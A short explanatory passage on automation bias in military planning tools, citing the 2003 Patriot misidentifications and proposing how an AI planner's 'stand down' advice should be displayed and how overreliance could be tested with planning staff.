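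Air defence offers a warning about trusting automated systems. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust its software. Planners usually have more time than a missile crew, but a fast tool can lead commanders to expect faster decisions, which leaves less time for checks.

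Relying on advice to stand down can also be a mistake. If HardNet-PPO recommended standing down in Basin Ridge, a planner might conclude that no safe attack existed, when the agent just hadn't found one. The display should therefore show "no approved plan found" and the number of attacks the agent had tried.

Bagci and colleagues leave testing with planning staff to future work. Such a trial could measure overreliance by mixing flawed plans with sound ones and including missions where the tool wrongly advises standing down. Researchers could compare how many errors planners catch with and without the tool, and check whether they catch fewer after a long run of good advice.
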